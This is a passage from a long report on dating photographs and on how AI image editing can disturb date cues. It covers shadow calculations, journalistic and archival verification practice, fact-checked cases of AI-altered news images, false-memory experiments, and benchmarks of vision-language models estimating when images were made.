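Removing a cue therefore does less damage than changing one. If an editor erases the number plate, the range of possible dates widens but still includes the true date. Altering the plate may shift the range so that it excludes the true date, and the reporter can't notice this unless another feature contradicts the new limit. Edits that alter several cues to agree with each other are the most dangerous, because reporters detect false dates largely through contradictions. A model that was good at inferring dates could make such edits very well.

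### The shadow method

Shadows turn the same reasoning into arithmetic. A vertical object of height $H$ that casts a shadow of length $L$ on level ground gives the height of the sun above the horizon, $h$:

$$\tan h = \frac{H}{L}$$

Only the ratio matters, so a reporter can measure both lengths on the screen. At solar noon, when the sun is at its highest, a place at latitude $\varphi$ in Europe has

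$$h = 90^\circ - \varphi + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the solar declination, meaning the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead at noon. It moves between about 23.4° south in December and 23.4° north in June, and so serves as a calendar.

If a photograph taken at solar noon at 50° north shows a 2 m pole with a 2 m shadow, the sun was 45° above the horizon and its declination was 45 − 90 + 50 = 5°. The sun reaches that declination on about 3 April as it moves north and again on about 10 September as it moves south. This happens every year, so the method can't identify the year. Leaves on the trees or people's coats may show which of the two dates is right.

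Suppose an edit lengthens the shadow by 10%, to 2.2 m. The sun then appears to be at 42.3°, which gives a declination of 2.3° and a date of about 27 March or 17 September. The estimate has shifted by a week, though few viewers would notice the extra 20 cm. The error is larger in midsummer, because the declination hardly changes from day to day around the solstice. On 21 June the pole's noon shadow is 1 m long, and an extra 10 cm would put the date nearly four weeks out.

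Ordinary resizing, without a generative model, can also cause this mistake. If the shadow runs straight across the frame, stretching the picture sideways by 10% to fit a wider format has the same effect, but enlarging it evenly does no harm.

The example assumes that the photograph dates from noon, which a reporter seldom knows. The long shadows in the street scene point to morning or evening. In that case the direction of the shadow is needed as well as its length. If $A$ is the direction of the sun, measured clockwise from north, then

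$$\sin\delta = \sin\varphi\,\sin h + \cos\varphi\,\cos h\,\cos A$$

This gives the declination at any hour, but it needs a second measurement, and so a second thing that an edit can spoil.

Lynch, in *Kingstown Postcard*, applied the method to a photograph of an Irish harbour town from about 1905. The shadows gave a solar time of about 08:20 and a date in either mid-April or late August, and the thick foliage made August more likely. ThatsMaths' *Image Processing Emerges from the Shadows* (2022) describes a comparison with a new photograph, which suggested that the time was right to within about 20 minutes. However, the two pictures differed by seven degrees in the height of the sun, enough to put the date out by perhaps two weeks. That error is twice the one caused by the lengthened shadow in the example, even though nobody had tampered with this photograph.

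Reporters more often know the date and need the time of day, for which the method works better. *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021), from Bellingcat, a group that specialises in investigating public online material, lists the conditions: a known place and date, an object and shadow roughly at right angles to the camera, level ground, and little lens distortion. In a test on a photograph from Jerusalem, the shadow gave a time of 09:37, while the camera had recorded 09:43. In a video from Yemen, a man's shadow was 1.74 times his height, which gave a time of 16:14. Fifteen minutes later the ratio would have been 2.02, so lengthening the shadow by 10% would have shifted the estimate by only about nine minutes. But the calculation also depends on the date, so a changed date stamp could make the estimated time wrong even if every shadow were unaltered.

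CyLab's *Shadow analysis #2*, from a Belgian research group, concludes that no method can give an exact date and time from shadows without other context, so the EBU tutorial overstates the method when it promises an "exact time and date." In CyLab's own example, the measurements put the sun at 44° on a March day when it never rose above 39°. Some specialists are more hopeful about old photographs. Suazo (2025), in *Shadows Analysis and Viewshed Georeferencing*, reports a "fairly low and constant margin of error" for a procedure that also reconstructs the geometry of the scene. Any such procedure still depends on the shadows being the ones the sun cast. An edit that removes the shadows leaves nothing to measure. If a model moves a lamp post and draws it a new shadow, the accuracy of any measurement depends on how accurately the model placed the sun.

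### Keeping the original and stating the doubt

All these methods rely on details that nobody thought important when they took the picture. Reporters can't know in advance which details will matter, or which method a colleague will want to try next year, so it is safest to store the file exactly as it arrived and work on copies. EBU tells journalists to archive the original post, download the file and compute its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, computing the hash again gives a different string.

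A changed hash does not prove tampering, although the tutorial says it does. Saving the picture in another format also changes the hash, even if every visible detail survives. A matching hash shows only that the file has stayed the same since the journalist downloaded it, so it would not reveal a date stamp faked before then.

Investigators who hope to take a case to court follow similar rules. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, covers using online material as evidence of serious crimes. According to AFCEA's summary, *The Berkeley Protocol*, the guide's principles include preserving material in a way that maintains its authenticity and documenting the chain of custody. Another account, also titled *Berkeley Protocol* (2025), divides the work into six phases and puts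 preservation before verification. That order makes sense because a post may disappear before an investigator can verify it.

An unedited version is also the simplest proof that someone has changed a picture. Dufour and colleagues found that fact-checks of altered images often show the original beside the fake, though less often in 2023, perhaps because a wholly generated image, unlike an edited family photograph, has no original. Tonglet and colleagues applied the same idea in software that looks for the oldest matching version of any image it flags as manipulated, because the alteration may have removed clues to where the picture came from.

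Even when journalists have the original, they can often establish only a range of times when it was made. First Draft warns that verification is "hardly ever foolproof" and asks reporters to be open about what they don't know. Bellingcat recommends giving a window of time rather than a single minute, and EBU has journalists log the earliest and latest possible dates and the reason for them. EBU also asks for at least two independent sources or methods to support any finding.

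Fact-checkers are similarly cautious about whether AI was used in a picture. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary et al., 2026) examined 112 Full Fact articles that raised the possibility. In 33 of them, the fact-checkers said without qualification that AI was involved, and in another 13 they called it almost certain or used similar words. In the remaining 66, they used weaker terms, such as "likely" or "possible", or gave no estimate. These verdicts concern how the content was made, not when, but they suggest that professionals are rarely certain about a file from a stranger.

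### What the two professions would ask of an editing model

Archivists' and journalists' methods overlap, although archivists rely more on custody and context and journalists more on what the picture shows. When evidence of custody is weak, archivists examine the record itself, as MacNeil describes. Journalists who run a reverse image search are trying to reconstruct a history that nobody recorded. Fact-checkers mention that search often, which suggests that they prefer an older copy, when they can find one, to an analysis of shadows.

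The two standards still require different things when the owner of the snapshot types "clean up this photo". An archivist would want the edited photo in a separate file, linked to the scan and to prints 16 and 18, with a note of what changed.

A note describing the edits is much less useful to a journalist, because it may not arrive with the picture. A platform that strips out the capture time can also strip out the note, and a screenshot preserves neither. The cues to when the picture was made therefore have to survive in the image itself. By a journalist's standard, the model would leave an unreadable poster blurred, keep number plates and shadow lengths unchanged, and remove nothing from the background as clutter. The date stamp would matter less to a journalist than to an archivist, because it is easy to fake and needs support from other cues anyway.

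This would be unworkable as a rule for every edit, because removing background clutter is one of the main reasons people use these tools, and almost any object can turn out to be a date cue. A reporter who can get the unedited file doesn't need the rule, because they can run every check on that file. Both professions would therefore gain more from an editing product that keeps the original and makes it easy to find than from one that tries to predict which details matter. This approach is weakest when a copy circulates without its original. In those cases the journalist's stricter demands still have some force, particularly for pictures of wars and disasters.

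Neither profession requires the model to work out the date. If it did, journalists would treat the result as a lead, because the EBU wants a person to check every date that an AI system supplies. The accuracy of such estimates needs testing, but the way reporters record their own shows what form they should take. An editor can check both clues in "Between August 1982 and May 1984, from the number plate and the shop next to the cinema", but can only accept or reject "September 1982".

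## Reported cases and studies of viewers: what altered images have done

Most of the well-documented incidents with AI-altered photographs concern a weapon, a face or the size of a fire, and only a few concern a date. But in several of the others, editing added or removed details that help to date the photograph, although whoever edited it apparently wanted only a clearer view.

### Sharpened pictures of real events

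On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the crucial moment is blurry, and someone used an AI tool to sharpen a frame. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, reports that videos from several angles show Pretti holding a phone. In the sharpened picture, the phone resembles a handgun. The Department of Homeland Security had said that Pretti approached officers with a handgun, but authenticated footage shows an agent taking one from the holster on Pretti's belt. The invented detail therefore supported the department's account of why the agents fired.

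Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compares the picture with the matching moment in the video. In the picture, a kneeling agent is missing his head and hands, a leg has merged with a gun on the ground, and the sole of a boot looks like a lump of rock or muddy ice. People shared it thousands of times. One was a retired US general, who posted it without a caption, and another was a former television presenter, who answered criticism by saying that a photo and an image are different things. Neither post makes clear what the person believed.

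Fact-checkers had three kinds of evidence that the picture had been altered: the distorted bodies, the original video, and SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's tools add to pictures they make or edit. Only the video could show that the object was a phone. The watermark showed that someone had used a Google tool, but not what the tool had changed.

Two of the flaws a detection specialist listed for Briceño involve details that can help date a picture. The shadows in the sharpened frame did not fully match the direction of the light, and the road had a granular asphalt surface where the videos show dirt and snow. If that frame were the only surviving picture, a reporter comparing it with weather records might look for a day with less snow.

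After a federal agent killed Renee Good in Minneapolis on 7 January, users asked Grok, the AI model on X, to show the face behind the agent's mask. Grok generated a different person's face, and The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) reports that this led people to target the wrong man. The article also says the White House posted a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong that had been deliberately altered to make her appear to cry during her arrest. The homeland security secretary's account had posted the unaltered version minutes earlier, so the change was easy to prove.

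In March 2026, several media outlets published a sharp picture of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from a jet. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026), in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, describe how fact-checkers at the news agency AFP traced it. The pilot appeared to have four fingers on each hand, and the file contained a SynthID watermark. But the fact-checkers also found an earlier copy on Telegram that was identical except that it was blurry and lacked the detail in the pilot's face. A video of the same scene had begun circulating on 2 March, satellite images confirmed the location, and reports from that day said Kuwait had mistakenly shot down three US warplanes.

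The event was real, and its date and place were right. A fact-checker who called the picture fake because of its watermark would have misled readers about all three. AFP could avoid this mistake because the evidence for the date was outside the sharpened file.

Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick also report on an altered picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq, after Iranian strikes on 1 March. The original showed a far smaller fire and a smaller column of smoke. The edit exaggerated the damage, and it could also confuse the order of events, since the size of a smoke column can help people put pictures of the same fire in sequence.

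At an election-night party in Michigan in November 2026, Olivia Reingold, a reporter for *The Free Press*, photographed a woman with designer shoes and a designer bag. The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* reports that other outlets noticed details in the published picture that the real products lack. Reingold then explained that ChatGPT had brightened and sharpened it, and added, "The observation holds."

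That may well be true of the brands, and a test based on the picture's purpose would require nothing more. But someone trying to date the picture would be worse off, because fashion houses revise their designs and an invented clasp or seam makes a bag a poor guide to the year.

### The portrait that lost a brooch

Of the reported cases, the portrait of Margaret Thompson, taken around 1885, most resembles the family snapshot. In *Genealogists Warn that AI Image Generators Threaten Historical Records*, Myers shows three versions of the same close-up: the original, a Photoshop edit from about 2020, and an edit made with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on 3 September 2025. Both edits were meant to convert the picture to black and white, adjust the contrast and remove spots. Gemini also changed Thompson's mouth and nose, distorted an ear, altered the neckline of the dress and left out a brooch.

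Nobody seems to have been misled, because the original survives and the genealogists who supplied the pictures were looking for such changes. They belong to a coalition that has since published guidelines for AI-altered historical images. The comparison is weak evidence about editing tools in general, since it covers one portrait and one output from a model that is now more than a year old. But it does show that a routine request can remove some of the details that help date a picture.

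Family historians often date an undated portrait by its clothes, so a redrawn neckline could move the estimate by years. The brooch could also help date the portrait. Myers suggests that it may have marked a purchase, a gift or an inheritance. If a will showed that Thompson inherited it in 1883, the portrait could be no older than that. The Gemini version removes this limit, and a descendant who had only that version would have no reason to look for the will.

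### Pictures with a false date

In September 2026, two images appeared online that seemed to show Donald Trump and Jeffrey Epstein on a yacht, both stamped "JUL 14 1985". Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Images Marked July 1985 Shows Trump and Epstein On Yacht* (2026) established that both were fabrications. The fact-checkers had no original photograph, so they compared the images with each other and found that the speckles and creases were in different places and that the coastlines and yachts in the background differed slightly. Detection tools from OpenAI and Hive Moderation, a company that screens online content, identified the images as AI-made.

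The stamp and the artificial wear made the images look like old prints. A Facebook page presented one of them as "newly discovered" and cited the 1985 date in its caption, which also mentioned earlier reports of the two men at social events in the 1990s. A genuine photograph from that date would have put them together years before those events. The page had labelled its post as AI content, but still treated the picture as a possible historical find in the caption. The caption also placed the yacht off the Florida Keys, which are almost flat, but the picture shows a hillside in the background.

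In an earlier case, the false date helped to expose the picture. Tereszcuk (2026), in *FAKE Photo Shows Donald Trump And Jeffrey Epstein With Young Girls*, examined an image with the handwritten date 7/7/1997. Epstein has dark hair in it, but a well-known photograph from 1 January 1997 shows him with silver hair. Hair dye could explain the difference, so it is suggestive at best. The picture's supposed source provided stronger evidence. A Facebook post said that the picture came from a particular file of documents released by the US Department of Justice, but the file doesn't contain it. In archivists' terms, the picture lacked the archival bond claimed for it. Hive's software did not flag the image as AI-made, so anyone who relied on the detector alone would have accepted it.

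An edit can also combine photographs from different dates. Full Fact's *Picture of Donald and Ivanka Trump with Jeffrey Epstein has been edited* describes a composite of two real photographs taken more than ten years apart. Full Fact does not mention AI, and older software can also make such composites. No single date is right for the whole picture. If the dating cues are precise enough, the earliest possible date for one half will be later than the latest possible date for the other, and a reporter could use that mismatch to detect the join without finding either source.

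In all three cases, someone made or combined pictures to tell a false story. None began with a person asking a model to tidy up a genuine dated photograph, so the cases are evidence of how useful a false date is to a forger but provide little evidence about edits that mislead by accident.

These reports cannot show how often altered pictures do harm. Fact-checkers choose pictures that many people have shared, and they do not count the sharpened photographs that misled nobody or that misled people without anyone finding out. People also discovered the alterations through glaring mistakes, such as the headless agent, or through an original that was still online. A changed date cue may leave no such trace, since a cinema poster for the wrong film looks like any other poster. Accidental date changes could therefore be rare in the case reports because they seldom happen or because people seldom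 notice them.

### Experiments on false memories

Experiments can measure how altered images affect viewers, though in artificial conditions. Psychologists used doctored photographs for this long before generative editing. In a 2002 study, 20 people saw a fake picture of a childhood ride in a hot-air balloon and did guided imagery exercises over three interviews. Half of them came to remember the ride, at least in part. However, Fstoppers' *How a Doctored Photo Created False Memories* (2026) attributes less than a third of the false memories to the picture. Most of the effect presumably came from the exercises and repeated interviews.

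Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested AI edits without an interviewer. They showed 200 people in the United States a set of 24 pictures for two minutes, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them a second set. Each of four groups of about 50 saw a different second set: the same pictures, a version in which the team had edited 12 of the 24 with Photoshop's AI tools, short AI-generated videos made from the originals, or videos made from the edited version. Participants then answered a question about a detail in each original, such as whether they remembered a military presence. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and a wrong answer counted as a false memory.

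The table gives the average share of false memories for the 12 pictures that the team edited, and for edits of each kind.

| Second set | All 12 pictures | People | Objects | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals again | 18.9% | 19.0% | 15.6% | 9.5% |
| Videos of originals | 23.7% | 24.0% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Edited pictures | 31.4% | 41.8% | 20.9% | 24.8% |
| Videos of edited pictures | 38.7% | 45.3% | 36.7% | 33.3% |

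On average, people who saw edited stills got about 3.8 of the 12 details wrong, compared with 2.3 for people who saw the originals twice. The gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect. For videos of edited pictures, it is about 1.2. Both gaps are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00025 for the stills, and far smaller for the videos). The groups did equally well on the 12 pictures that nobody had edited.

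The comparison is slightly unfair because only the control group saw the correct details a second time. If that were the whole explanation, people who saw the edited pictures should have said "unsure" more often, but the share of unsure answers was about 15% in both groups. Correct answers made up 66% of the total in the control group and 54% in the group that saw edited pictures. The edited pictures seem to have replaced some right answers with wrong ones, although participants may also have mixed up which of two similar sets a detail came from.

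The effect of altered images on viewers' confidence is less clear. Yildirim (2026), in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*, says that people who viewed altered images were overly confident in their false recollections. In the paper, average confidence in false memories was 4.5 out of 7 in the control group, 5.0 for edited stills and 5.4 for videos of edited pictures. Only the figure for videos differed significantly from the control group's.

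The results for edited settings are the most relevant to dates. The paper names three such edits, which are removing melting ice, changing the time of day and changing the background. The first two alter date cues, since ice can indicate the season or even the decade. The percentages fit three pictures per person, which would mean about 14 false answers out of 147 in the control group and 38 out of 153 among people who saw edited stills. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory and give no separate result for the time of day. They also report that videos of edited settings produced 2.2 times as many false memories as the control, but their averages give a ratio of 3.5.

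Every participant had some warning from the "AI-enhanced" label on the second set. The effect still appeared, but the study had no unlabelled group, so it is unknown whether the label reduced it. Familiarity with AI filters and distrust of the media made no significant difference. Older people made slightly fewer errors, about one fewer for every 30 years of age.

The test took place minutes after people saw pictures of strangers and public figures, so it is unknown how long the errors would last or whether people would make them about their own past. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it* describes a related experiment in which people watched footage of a robbery and then answered questions, some of which mentioned a car that was not in the footage. About a third of those who got the misleading questions later remembered the robbers arriving by car, and the false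 memory was still present after a week.

That suggestion came in words, and written material seems able to distort memory as much as pictures do. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports a study in which misleading AI summaries of a video cut eyewitnesses' accuracy from 84% to 45%. In a 2025 study that Yildirim mentions, deepfakes and AI-written texts both planted memories of political scandals that never happened. A model that rewrites someone's diary or old e-mail could plausibly similarly distort that person's memory, though neither experiment tested this.

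### When people edit their own past

People who edit their own photographs know they have changed them, and they may have good reasons for it. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people in Australia to bring photographs from about one, five and ten years earlier and edit them with a generative model. The researchers asked them to consider how they had felt, how they would share or display the picture, and whether it matched their memory. The participants produced 105 edited photographs containing 133 requested changes. The most common purpose was to strengthen a mood (29 requests), while only six requests aimed to improve technical quality.

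All 12 people said that editing made them notice new details or associations, often linked to events they had forgotten. Three compared editing to reliving the occasion. Four added temporal context to their pictures with text recording places, people or times. One of them, who labelled photographs of a school trip and a graduation, explained that "remembering a specific date is meaningful to me."

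The study has no comparison group, so an hour spent discussing the unedited photographs might have revived just as many memories. It still gives a reason not to treat every alteration of a personal picture as damage, because the participants wanted a picture that matched what Wu and colleagues call "felt memory", the event as they remembered experiencing it.

Editing a photograph to match a memory can falsify its temporal context. One woman who remembered a day as unbearably hot added sunshine to an overcast photograph of it. The original was consistent with her memory, since a cloudy day can be very hot, but the edited version contradicts the weather records. Participants rated the four weather edits at 4.75 out of 5 for realness, where 3 meant as real as the original.

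Another woman had the model tidy up a row of birthday balloons in a photograph taken after some of the letters had fallen off. She preferred the edited version, although it misspelled "Birthday", because the balloons had looked neat when she first opened the door. The edit made the photograph look as if it had been taken earlier in the party. It may be a better souvenir, but someone putting the party photographs in order would now place it too early.

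Seven participants noticed that the model had removed contextual details they wanted to keep. When one asked it to delete a crowd, it also removed a pier, which made it harder for her to recall exactly where she had been. When another asked for a car door to be open, the model replaced the original right-hand-drive car with a left-hand-drive one. Either change would mislead a reporter trying to find the location. After disappointing results, five participants began writing more detailed prompts or telling the model to leave the rest of the picture alone.

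Eight participants worried that the edits might later affect their memories. One had exchanged hats with a friend on a trip and used the model to put her own hat back on her head. She then reflected that she might forget the story of the swap if the convincing new version stayed on her phone. Another participant extended a photograph to show the whole of a fishing boat because she might otherwise forget what it looked like, but the model may have invented most of the boat she will now remember.

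### From altered details to altered dates

No published experiment appears to have changed the date on a picture and later asked people when the event took place, so the case for concern rests on indirect evidence. The sharpened frame from Minneapolis and the Thompson portrait show that edits can disturb date cues even when nobody asked for them to be changed. The memory experiment shows that some people will report the altered version of a setting as the one they saw. Together, these findings make it plausible that an edit could lead someone to misdate an event, but they give no estimate of how often that would happen.

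A false year may also work differently from the altered details in the experiment, by misleading people without creating a false memory. Participants had seen the ice and the daylight, so they had memories to compare with the edited pictures. Few people remember the year of an ordinary family outing, so they look at the date stamp. If someone changed the snapshot's date to 1992, its owner would probably not remember the true year and could copy the error into a caption, an album or a family tree.

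The evidence doesn't favour a model that refuses every edit involving dates. The man who labelled his graduation photograph and the people who made the yacht images both added a date to a picture, and the difference was whether the date was true. Even an honest request can go wrong. In the editing study, the model failed to add requested text once and misspelled it twice.

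## Tests of whether models can tell when an image was made

An editing model would have to date a picture before it could flag a false date or match a rebuilt cinema poster to its period. Researchers have tested this ability on news photographs, holiday scenes, cars and paintings, mostly with models about a year old or older.

### How a model gets from a picture to a date

The cheapest method uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a picture or a sentence. Some models learn to give similar lists to a picture and a sentence that describes it. Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025), in *A Matter of Time*, wrote one sentence for each year from 1700 to 2024, such as "Was built in the year 1982", and looked for the sentence that best matched each picture. If $I$ is the picture's embedding and $T_y$ is the embedding of the sentence for year $y$, the predicted year is

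$$y_{\text{pred}} = \arg\max_{y}\; I^{\top} T_y$$

The product $I^{\top} T_y$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the lists are alike.

TIME10k is a collection of 10,091 images of manufactured objects. Of the 37 models tested on it, the best misdated images by 6.2 years on average and the worst by 145. The best model's average error was 2.6 years for cars and phones, but 18 for ships and 33 for musical instruments. Cars and phones make up 87% of the collection, so the overall average mostly reflects the easy cases.

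The wording of the sentences also affected accuracy. One type of model was off by an average of 48 years when the text was only a year, 7.4 years with "Was built in the year", and 14.2 years with "First appeared in the year", even though that last phrase describes the task most exactly. The models probably rely on phrases that often accompany such pictures on the web, and little on knowledge of car history.

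TIME10k's dates are the years when the objects first appeared, which may be long before they were photographed. A car's year therefore gives only the earliest year the photograph could have been taken, like the limits that reporters work out by hand. A product that treated it as the year of the photograph would date most street scenes too early, because most cars on the road are not new.

A more direct test is to ask a vision-language model what year an image was made. The model can use any cue in the picture, including the event shown, but it is harder to know which cue produced the answer.

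*NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) dates news photographs by matching them to articles. Its collection has 88,859 articles from *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*, published between 2010 and 2023. A language model wrote up to five captions for each article, describing pictures that could plausibly go with it. Given a photograph, the software finds the captions with the most similar embeddings, groups their articles by place and publication date, ranks the groups and takes the date of the top article. The method is meant for pictures that a reverse image search can't find, so the team removed every article containing a test picture.

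The method rarely found the exact date. The top article had the right date for 3.2% of the test pictures, and one of the top five had it for 9.6%. A vision-language model given the top three articles got the exact date for at most 4.8%. An exact date is a strict standard, and many of the wrong answers did move closer to the right date. But irrelevant articles can also mislead a model. In a sample of 50 pictures, the articles corrected five wrong locations and made six right ones wrong, although they improved results on the full test. The method can't help date the family snapshot, because no newspaper covered the outing.

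Families often know when the people in their photos were born, a clue that newspapers lack. *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (2025) describes a method that estimates when a photo was taken by adding a person's apparent age to their known birth year. If a girl in the snapshot was born in 1976 and looks six, the photo dates from about 1982. Retouching could make the estimate wrong. If her mother was born in 1950 and smoother skin makes the mother look 27 instead of 32, the estimate moves from 1982 to 1977, even though the cars and the poster are unchanged.

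### Naming the year

The best figures for direct questions come from Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Time*. They asked ten models to name the year in which each of 1,028 photographs from Wikimedia Commons was taken. The photographs date from 1952 to 2025 and show sports events, political meetings, disasters, electronic products and other subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the exact year for 55.6% of them and was wrong by 1.9 years on average. GPT-5.2 named the exact year for 41.0%, with an average error of 3.6 years. The weakest model, InternVL3.5-8B, had an average error of 12.4 years, worse than the 9.9 years that would result from answering "2012" every time.

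Zhou and colleagues removed every picture with a readable year in it, which made the test harder than many real cases. It was easier in other ways, because they dropped cityscapes with too few clues and many of the remaining pictures show famous events, such as a World Cup or an Olympic opening ceremony. A model that recognises the event can recall the year without using clues such as clothing. *Mandela-Bench* gives some reason to suspect that models do this, since it concludes that they rely on memory of famous images rather than on what the images show.

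Zhou and colleagues argue that their test measures more than recall, because letting models consult Wikipedia and Wikimedia barely helped. One model's score rose from 35.8% to 37.0%, and another's fell. The result is weak evidence, since the search relied on simple keyword matching and a large model may have memorised the events. The same models would probably identify the year less often on family photographs.

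Another part of the test more closely resembles how an archivist uses related records. Each model read about a historical event and had to choose which of four photographs, none of which showed the event, came from the same year. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 84% of the time and GPT-5.2 50%, while the open models averaged 28%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A strong model might therefore be able to use a letter that mentions a strike to help date the photograph enclosed with it. None of these tests required models to date letters, e-mails or office papers.

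### Ordinary photographs, seasons and hours

The closest test for pictures without famous events is *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026). It uses 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, chosen to avoid landmarks and prominent text, with true answers taken from the time and place of capture. Models had to give the season, month, local time and location, but not the year. Two groups of people answered the same questions from the pictures alone.

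| | Season | Month | Time, to within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 19% | 29% |
| Best model on each question | 66% | 48% | 34% |
| Undergraduates | 69% | 28% | 42% |
| Geology and geography graduates | 87% | 46% | 58% |

The best model was slightly better than the graduates at identifying the month but much worse at identifying the hour. The models were much better at identifying places than times. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right country 77% of the time, compared with 68% for the graduates.

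Even when the sun and shadows were the main clue, GPT-5-mini estimated the time of day to within an hour for less than a quarter of the pictures. Bellingcat's investigators used shadows to get within minutes of the correct time, but they already knew the place and the date. The models seem to use shadows as a general sign of morning or evening without working out the angle of the sun. For night pictures, their answers clustered around popular times such as 20:30. They also sometimes confused sunrise with sunset, an error of about half a day.

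Wasi and colleagues also found that the models were overconfident about the finer details of time. An editing model that added "about 4 p.m., early October" to a photograph's description could therefore mislead readers about when it was taken.

### Black and white as a sign of age

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether models treat black and white as evidence of age. They made 1,200 pairs of colour photographs, each pair from a single category such as sports, and asked the models which picture was older. They then repeated the question with only the older picture changed to black and white, and then with only the newer one changed.

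| Share of correct answers | Both in colour | Older picture grey | Newer picture grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 88.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 86.3% | 56.8% |
| Average of eight open models | 68.2% | 83.8% | 42.2% |

With both pictures in colour, GPT-5.2 usually identified the older one, but turning the newer one grey removed most of its advantage over random guessing, which would score 50%. Six of the eight open models scored below 50% in this condition, so the missing colour led them to the wrong answer more often than not. In one example, GPT-5.2 judged a black-and-white picture of guards at the late Queen's resting place to be older than a modern colour press photograph.

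Telling models about the problem raised their accuracy on some pairs but lowered it on others. Zhou and colleagues asked five open models to consider whether their answer would change if the colours were swapped. The gap between the two grey conditions shrank from 48.5 to 27.5 percentage points, which the team counts as a gain in robustness. But their results by category imply that accuracy rose from about 39% to 49% with the newer picture in grey and fell from about 87% to 76% with the older picture in grey, so more than half of the narrowing came from models doing worse on the pairs where the shortcut had helped.

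The gap varied widely with the content of the picture. With the added instruction, it was only 8 points for electronic products but 38 for sports. A phone's design seems to give a model enough evidence of the date to outweigh the effect of colour, whereas a football match may not.

The experiment only removed colour, so applying its results to recoloured pictures is an inference. If removing colour makes a model date a photograph earlier, colouring a print from 1943 probably makes the model date it later. A checker might then dispute a true caption on the coloured version. It might also accept "1950" for a recent photograph with a black-and-white filter. The effect could differ between estimating a single picture's year and choosing between two pictures. Restoring the faded colours of the 1982 snapshot may also have less effect than colouring a grey print.

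A carefully designed product would therefore estimate the date from the scan before changing its colours. That doesn't help when someone else has already colourised the uploaded file.

### What a year-mismatch warning would do

An editing product could infer a year from the scene and warn the user whenever it differs from the year stamped on the picture. If the stamp is correct, every wrong inference would cause a false alarm. On photographs like those in *Seeing Time*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an accuracy of 55.6%, would give false alarms for about 44% of correctly dated pictures, and GPT-5.2 for about 59%.

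The product would also have to hide the stamp from the model while it made the estimate. Otherwise the model could copy the year from the stamp, and its estimate would appear to confirm a forged stamp.

A more lenient rule would allow for some error. Zhou and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, for both a year and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Their results can be used to calculate how often three versions of the rule would flag a true date.

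| When the product warns | False alarms, as a share of all pictures |
|---|---|
| The years differ at all | 63% |
| They differ by more than three years | 31% |
| They differ by more than three years and the model's confidence is at least 95 | 6% |

The last rule looks much better, but it would never warn about the two thirds of pictures on which the model was less confident. Allowing three years either way also lets small falsifications through. If the model correctly dated the snapshot to 1982, the rule would catch a stamp changed to 1992 but not one changed to 1984. A stronger model should do better on all three rules. These rates cover only true dates. The share of warnings that expose a real falsification also depends on how rare false dates are.

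The confidence scores were useful for ranking the answers but overstated how often they were right. When Qwen3-VL-8B gave a score of 95 to 99, it had the exact year 58% of the time and was within three years 82% of the time. It never gave a score below 60, even though most of its answers were wrong.

### Giving a range instead of a year

A model can give an earliest and a latest date for an image, and developers can check how often its ranges contain the true date. Schneider and Bell (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models*, tried this on 6,000 paintings, prints, drawings and sculptures made between 1400 and 2000.

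They first trained software to estimate three dates from each work's embedding: one that the true date should precede only 10% of the time, a middle estimate, and one that it should exceed only 10% of the time. The outer two form a range that ought to contain the true date in 80% of cases. To check this, they used 600 works that the software had not trained on. If work $i$ has a true date $y_i$ and a predicted range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, a standard measure of how far the date falls outside the range is

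$$s_i = \max(l_i - y_i,\; y_i - u_i)$$

A positive value means that the range missed the true year. In a step called conformal calibration, they then chose a number of years $q$ large enough to cover about 80% of these values and widened every new range to run from $l - q$ to $u + q$.

Before this change, the date ranges from three models trained on pictures and text contained the true date only 58% to 64% of the time. Afterwards they contained it 80% to 82% of the time, but their average width had grown from about 180 years to between 235 and 254. These widths are a poor guide to results for family photographs, because snapshots should allow much narrower ranges than art from six centuries.

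The method itself would carry over and would let developers choose the rate of false alarms. If a product warned only when the stated year fell outside an 80% range, it would wrongly warn about roughly 20% of true dates. A 95% range would cut this to about 5%, but the wider range would miss more false dates.

That promise holds only on average. For one of the models, the calibrated ranges contained the true date for 95% of eighteenth-century works but only 60% of fifteenth-century works and 73% of twentieth-century works. The model dated uncertain works too close to the middle of the period, so its dates for twentieth-century works were 69 years too early on average. A product calibrated on photographs from 1950 to 2025 could have the same problem with the oldest and newest ones.

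Style, like colour, can mislead a model. Schneider and Bell show a drawing of a pulpit from 1961 that the model dated far too early. The drawing uses religious ornament from a much earlier period. A model might make a similar mistake with a photograph of a costume drama or a carefully restored tram.

### Checking a period that someone has stated

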